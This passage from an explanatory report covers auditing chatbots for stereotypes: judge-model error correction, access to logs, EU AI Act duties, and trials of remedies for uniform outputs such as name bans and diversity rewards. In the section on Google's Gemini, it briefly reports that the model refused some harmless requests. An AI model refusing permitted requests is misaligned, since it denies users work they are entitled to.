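true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

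This gives (0.46 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 45.6%, for women's names and 42.2% for men's names. The corrected gap is 3.3 points, and the average share of women is 43.9%.

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both groups. If its false-alarm rate were 5% under men's names and 8% under women's, its labels would show a gap of 1.7 points even if the stories were equally likely to feature women. A thousand human labels could easily be too few to detect this difference in error rates. Hiding the user's name from the judge removes one cause of the difference. An audit of several countries would also need annotators from each one, especially for a question like "Is this a harmful stereotype?"

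The verdict on the portrayal depends on the reference:

| Reference | Share of women | Difference in the stories |
|---|---|---|
| US residents | 49.8% | 5.9 points lower |
| US chief executives | 33.0% | 10.9 points higher |

The 3.3-point gap between names doesn't depend on either reference, so it is the firmer finding. The company still has to decide whether the gap is harmful, since some users may like characters who resemble them.

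The company has probably tested other features, such as the executive's age, manner and success. If it tests 200 features at the usual 5% threshold, about ten will appear to differ by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00025. The gap in this example would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.00002, so it passes. The company could also search for features in half of the requests and test only the promising ones in the other half.

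*CuBEs* compares scores with and without a cultural setting for 78 combinations of model and behaviour. In 14 of them, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. About four would do so by chance even if the setting never made a difference, so the setting probably affects some scores, but some of the 14 differences may be due to chance.

The company repeats the audit after each update to the model. Reusing the same 10,000 requests makes the versions easier to compare, while a fresh sample shows whether people now ask for different things. If the judging model has also changed, the company needs to rescore the old stories, or a change in the judge could be mistaken for a change in the chatbot. If the measured gap falls from 3 points to 1.5, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, the fall could still be due to chance, so it would be too early to announce an improvement.

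### What outsiders can see

An outside researcher can repeat most of these steps, but not the first. Companies know what people ask, how often they ask it, which details the chatbot has stored, and what hidden instructions it receives. They can also test a model before release. In its GPT-5.5 card, for example, OpenAI estimates how often the model would produce disallowed content in response to a set of de-identified messages that resembles real traffic.

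Outsiders can write their own prompts or use public collections of conversations, such as LMSYS and WildChat. If the request in the example also occurs once in 5,000 chats there, a collection of a million would contain only about 200. Running each one once with each kind of name would reliably detect only gaps of at least about 14 points. Repeating each one many times would reveal little more about requests in general. The people in public collections may also differ from ordinary users, since they knew researchers would see their chats.

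Outsiders have one advantage in that they don't choose results to protect their own product. OpenAI's system cards give overall scores for the fairness test but not the full set of prompts and answers, so readers can't check which stereotypes GPT-4o flagged or missed.

Opening the logs to everyone would create a worse problem, because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages. Removing names and addresses doesn't make a conversation anonymous if it describes an unusual illness in a small town. In the 2024 study, OpenAI removed personal details from the private chats before the language model analysed them, and published only statistics and generic descriptions from those chats. The crowd workers who checked the model's judgements saw only public conversations, and the published examples also came from public conversations.

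That protected users but weakened the check, because the judge's agreement with people is known only for public chats and has to be assumed for private ones. A company could instead ask some users for permission to show their chats to human raters, although those who agree may have less sensitive conversations. It could also let an independent auditor run tests on the company's computers and export only counts, leaving out any group so small that an individual could be identified. The auditor would know what people asked for without publishing anyone's messages, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

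Publishing the counts would also help when readers disagree about the reference. In the example, a reader who prefers the workforce share and one who prefers the resident share could both use the same 43.9%. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that providers and deployers should focus on gathering information that supports later action rather than on enforcing particular fairness outcomes. This approach suits a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can fully predict, but disclosure alone does not oblige the company to change anything.

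### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act does not explicitly require anyone to audit chatbot conversations for stereotypes. The closest provision is Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Under the Act, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to belong to this class.

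Discrimination can fall within that duty. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) covers foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination. But recitals only help to interpret the law, and the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider could argue that stereotyping does not qualify because older and weaker models also produce it. The counterargument is that more people use the most capable models, and use them for more of their writing, so the same small bias has larger effects.

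The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, leaves them a similar choice. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on that list, but signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, and decide whether their model poses a systemic risk of that kind. They must analyse the risk in depth only if they decide that it does, and even then the code doesn't require a test on real conversations.

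The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they detect identifiable biases in training data, where applicable. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many recruitment tools, to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and they would not normally cover someone asking a general chatbot for a story. The Act lets the European Commission demand information from providers and evaluate their models, but it gives independent researchers no general right to see conversation logs.

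## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried to change unwanted defaults by rewording the prompt, banning common answers and retraining the model. Each trial also tests a theory of what causes the default. For example, if a new prompt brings back missing answers, training made those answers rare without erasing them.

### Asking for five answers at once

Zhang and colleagues designed verbalised sampling to counter mode collapse, which they trace to raters' taste for familiar text, without retraining the model. A simplified version of the prompt is:

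> Give five possible responses to this request, and state how probable each one is. Choose them at random from everything you might write. Request: a short story about a bear.

A stricter version accepts only responses with a stated probability below 10%. Lowering that limit makes the answers more varied.

The researchers tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 answers to each prompt. They measured variety as 1 minus the average cosine similarity, and the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. In one example, five separate requests for a joke about cars all produced the same joke about a fork in the road, while the new prompt produced five different jokes.

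That gain might come from the probabilities or simply from asking for five answers. People's ratings of how different two answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), help to separate the two:

| Request | Jokes | Stories | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1.83 | 2.74 | 1.90 |
| Five answers | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.07 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 3.01 | 3.06 | 2.39 |

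Asking for five jokes produced nearly all of the improvement, but asking for five stories produced almost none. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), which used simple questions with many answers, the original verbalised prompt did worse than a plain request for many answers with both GPT-4o and a small Llama model. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers per question, its coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the verbalised prompt. The Llama model scored 92.4% and 89.3%.

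The basic method lowered the quality of the writing somewhat, as judged by another model, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Larger models wrote better when they reasoned first or gave further batches of answers over several turns. On questions such as "Name a US state", nearly all the answers remained correct. The method also costs more to run because the model writes five stories for a user who may want only one.

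The strongest evidence about the cause comes from poems by the 70B version of Tülu 3. Variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 10.8% after preference training, when the model was given an ordinary request. The verbalised prompt raised it to about 30% without changing the model, so most of the lost variety must still have been recoverable after post-training. The prompt could recover rare answers whatever had made them rare, so this result doesn't show that raters' taste caused the loss.

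Average similarity also can't show whether a model gives many different answers or only five. If every user got the same list of five jokes and picked one at random, two users would pick the same joke 20% of the time, but there would still be only five jokes among all users. If they all picked the first joke on the list, everyone would still end up with the same one.

### Banning the most common names

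Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested whether suppressing one name merely promotes another, using 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, the chance that two characters in a model's stories shared a name averaged 7.3%. They split that chance into a part due to already common names and a part due to other names. They then tried several remedies, including a ban on each model's 20 most common names and a reviewing model that flagged overused names to be changed.

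| Method | Match on an already common name | Match on another name | Real first names, English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Reviewing model | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Name counter | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban did make some new names common. Google's Gemma used "Hemlock" 44 times, and models often invented names instead of using real ones. But the total chance of a match fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, so the paper's claim that the new names concentrate "just as heavily" is overstated. The clearest exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely named its characters until the ban drew attention to names, and then called 78 of them Zorvath. Simply telling models to avoid clichéd names did not help.

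The name counter worked best. The model writes a story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalised sampling. Software scores each name by its share of characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run, whichever is larger. In one version, the chance of picking a set is proportional to:

weight = stated probability × exp(−λ × total score of its names)

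λ sets the penalty for common names. Suppose one set contains Elara, with a stated probability of 60% and a score of 0.2, and another contains Marta, with a stated probability of 10% and a score of 0. If λ is 10, their weights are 0.08 and 0.10, so Marta becomes the more likely choice. The table shows a stricter version, which rejects names with scores of 2% or more whenever it has an alternative.

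Proposing five sets without counting names cut repetition by 89%, and adding the strict counter raised the cut to 95%. Those averages understate the counter's importance, because without it Elara remained one model's most common name throughout a run of 209 stories. Verbalised sampling treats each request separately, so it does not stop a name from building up across requests. A public chatbot would need a counter shared by all its users.

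The strict method used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Three readers, one of them the lead author, compared some of the stories without knowing which method produced each one. They found the strict method's names more natural in six of the eight comparisons they could decide, but judged the ordinary stories more creative in seven of ten. Both results could be due to chance. The strict method repeats names less than human fiction does, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues do not settle how much repetition would be right.

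### Training on people's answers

The right amount of repetition is easier to define when there is a particular group of people to imitate. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model with such a group by calculating:

collision ratio = chance that two of the model's answers match / chance that two people's answers match

The researchers had four small models answer questions from three opinion surveys as members of various demographic groups. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9.

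The researchers then trained the models on real respondents' answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Smaller training sets could push the ratio further from 1. On one survey, the ratio for the model that had started closest to 1 rose to 2.2 before it fell back toward 1 with more examples.

Another test compared the structure of the models' programs with that of people's solutions to the same coding problems. Programs from two Gemma models varied less than people's, and programs from two Qwen models varied more. Training moved all four models towards the human level. Some of Qwen's extra variety may have come from mistakes, because the models' programs only had to be valid Python, whereas the human programs had all solved their problems.

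The paper also proves a limit on how far a model's variety can differ from people's. If P(y) is the share of people who give answer y, and Q(y) is the model's probability of giving it, then:

difference in collision probability ≤ √(Σ P(y) · ln[P(y) / Q(y)]), summed over all answers y

Training on examples reduces the sum under the square root, so a model that learns people's answers well enough must also learn how varied they are. This counts against the theory that language models' answers are inevitably too uniform.

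A collision ratio of 1 doesn't show that a model's answers match people's. If 70% of people answer "yes" to a question and a model answers "no" 70% of the time, the ratio is 1 even though the model usually gives the minority answer. The method also needs thousands of answers from the right people. Surveys supply those, but for love stories about nurses, a developer would have to decide whose stories to collect.

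### Rewarding answers that differ

Reinforcement learning can encourage variety without a group to imitate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe a method called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier groups the ones that mean much the same. Each answer then earns:

reward = quality score × share of the other answers that differ from it

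If two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug", each differs from two of the other three jokes and so keeps two-thirds of its quality score. A repeated joke with a quality score of 0.9 would then score 0.6, less than an original joke with a quality score of 0.7.

The table compares DARLING with training on quality alone. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, is how often GPT-4o picked the model's answers over another model's on a standard test.

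| Model and measure | Before training | Quality alone | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, different answers per prompt | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | 31.9% | 48.7% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, different answers per prompt | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, win rate | 44.6% | 73.3% | 80.4% |

Rewarding only quality cut the smaller model's variety by more than half. DARLING, which also rewards variety, started from the same models and prompts, avoided this loss and raised win rates further. The choice of reward can therefore reduce variety, and answers can improve without becoming more alike.

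One example suggests a drawback of DARLING training that the win rates may miss. A user asked for a single suggestion of where to buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it gave lengthy reasons each time, though the user had asked for none.

DARLING varies answers across users without requiring them to change their prompts. But its classifier counts any difference in meaning, so eight stories with different plots could earn the full reward even if every nurse were called Sarah.

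Later methods are designed to make variety easier to control. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses labels in the prompt to get different kinds of answer. Before reinforcement learning begins, *PRISM* (2026) prepares a model to produce several correct approaches, which preserved variety during training on maths and code.

### Reasoning in other languages

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually in English when the request is in English. Xu and Zhang tested whether reasoning in English makes the answers less varied in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026). They started the model's reasoning with a few words in another language, such as Hebrew, then steered the model back to English for the answer, so a user would see only English.

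Researchers collected 15 answers to each request. Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 different answers when it reasoned in English, an average of 5.4 across the other languages, and 6.6 when it reasoned in a different language for each answer. Across four models, reasoning in languages other than English lowered average quality by 1.0 to 2.2 points out of 100, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

The models' answers varied more with languages that they represented less like English. This fits the theory that English reasoning leads to a narrow set of ideas, but models may also make more mistakes in languages they know less well. With Tagalog, one DeepSeek model's share of different answers rose from 38% to 52%, while its quality score fell from 95.8 to 90.7. Poor answers are unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because Hebrew raised Qwen3-8B's share from 29% to 41% and lowered its quality score by only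 1.3 points.

Xu and Zhang also asked questions from the World Values Survey and measured how evenly the answers were spread over the options, on a scale from 0 to 100. Mixing languages raised Qwen3-8B's score from 40 to 59. Xu and Zhang report that this method consistently scored highest, but asking for novel answers scored higher on Qwen3-32B (53.4 compared with 50.4). A model that picked options at random would score close to 100, so a higher score doesn't mean the answers reflect what people in any country believe.

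### Google's correction

In early February 2024, Google added the ability to generate images of people to its Gemini app, then switched it off about three weeks later. According to the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google had adjusted the feature to show a range of people because a user who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

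According to Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, the adjustment "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan doesn't explain how the adjustment worked or how often it failed.

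A correction is itself a default, because it also fills in details that the user left out. The difficulty is knowing which of those details can vary. "A person walking a dog" and "a German soldier in 1943" both leave race unstated, but most German soldiers in 1943 were white. Google's correction would have looked successful in a test that used only prompts like the first. Trials of a correction therefore need to include prompts where varied outputs would be wrong, as well as prompts where the outputs lack variety.

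Removing a correction also leaves a default in place. In Balestri's 2026 test of a later Gemini image model, classification software labeled none of 1,600 faces as Black or Asian. This is nearly the opposite of the fault seen in 2024, but it doesn't show that Google overreacted to the events of that year, since the model was different.

### Four ways to choose a nurse

In Rios-Sialer's test of a prompt similar to "a short story about a nurse in an American hospital", the nurse was a woman in 73% of stories and a man in 2%. A designer who wants to change this could match the nurse's gender to a reference distribution, randomise it, ask the user or personalise it.

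**Matching a reference** would make about 13% of the nurses men if the designer used the nursing workforce, or about half if the designer used the resident population. Over a million stories, that choice changes the number of male nurses by roughly 370,000. The developer has to collect the data and defend the choice. Readers from small groups are also at a disadvantage, because a group with a 0.1% share would appear in only one story in a thousand.

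**Randomising** could give men and women equal chances of appearing. Raising the temperature is an unreliable way to do this, since Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that answers remained too similar even at high temperatures. Ordinary software could instead pick "man" or "woman" at random and add the word to the prompt, though the designer would still have to choose the categories and the odds. The software could also repeat the kind of mistake Google made, by adding the wrong word when a request implies a gender without stating it. For example, a story about a US Army nurse in 1943 should be about a woman, because the Army did not commission men as nurses at the time.

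**Asking the user** avoids guessing but takes time, even from users who don't mind either way. ChatGPT received roughly 210 million requests for new text a day in mid-2025. If each led to a question that took five seconds to answer, users would spend about 290,000 hours a day answering. The nurse's sex is also only one of many details a request leaves open, and anyone who chose "no preference" would still get a default.

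**Personalising** would use information the chatbot has about the user. A user in Lagos might get a Nigerian nurse working in Chicago, whether or not they wanted one. Zhong and colleagues found that profiles can pull a model's answers towards what is typical of the user's group, which disadvantages people who differ from others in that group. Users also give up some privacy. Personalising could also hide a lack of variety. If women always got female nurses and men always got male ones, the overall mix would look balanced, but no user would see both.

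Of the remedies described here, only Google's adjustment ran in a public product. The trials of verbalised sampling and the name counter included commercial models but used the researchers' own prompts. Researchers tested the other training and reasoning methods on open models with standard test sets. OpenAI's name study used real ChatGPT requests, but it tested whether stored names led to stereotypes, not whether personal details made answers suit people better. In none of these trials did the model ask the user questions before answering.
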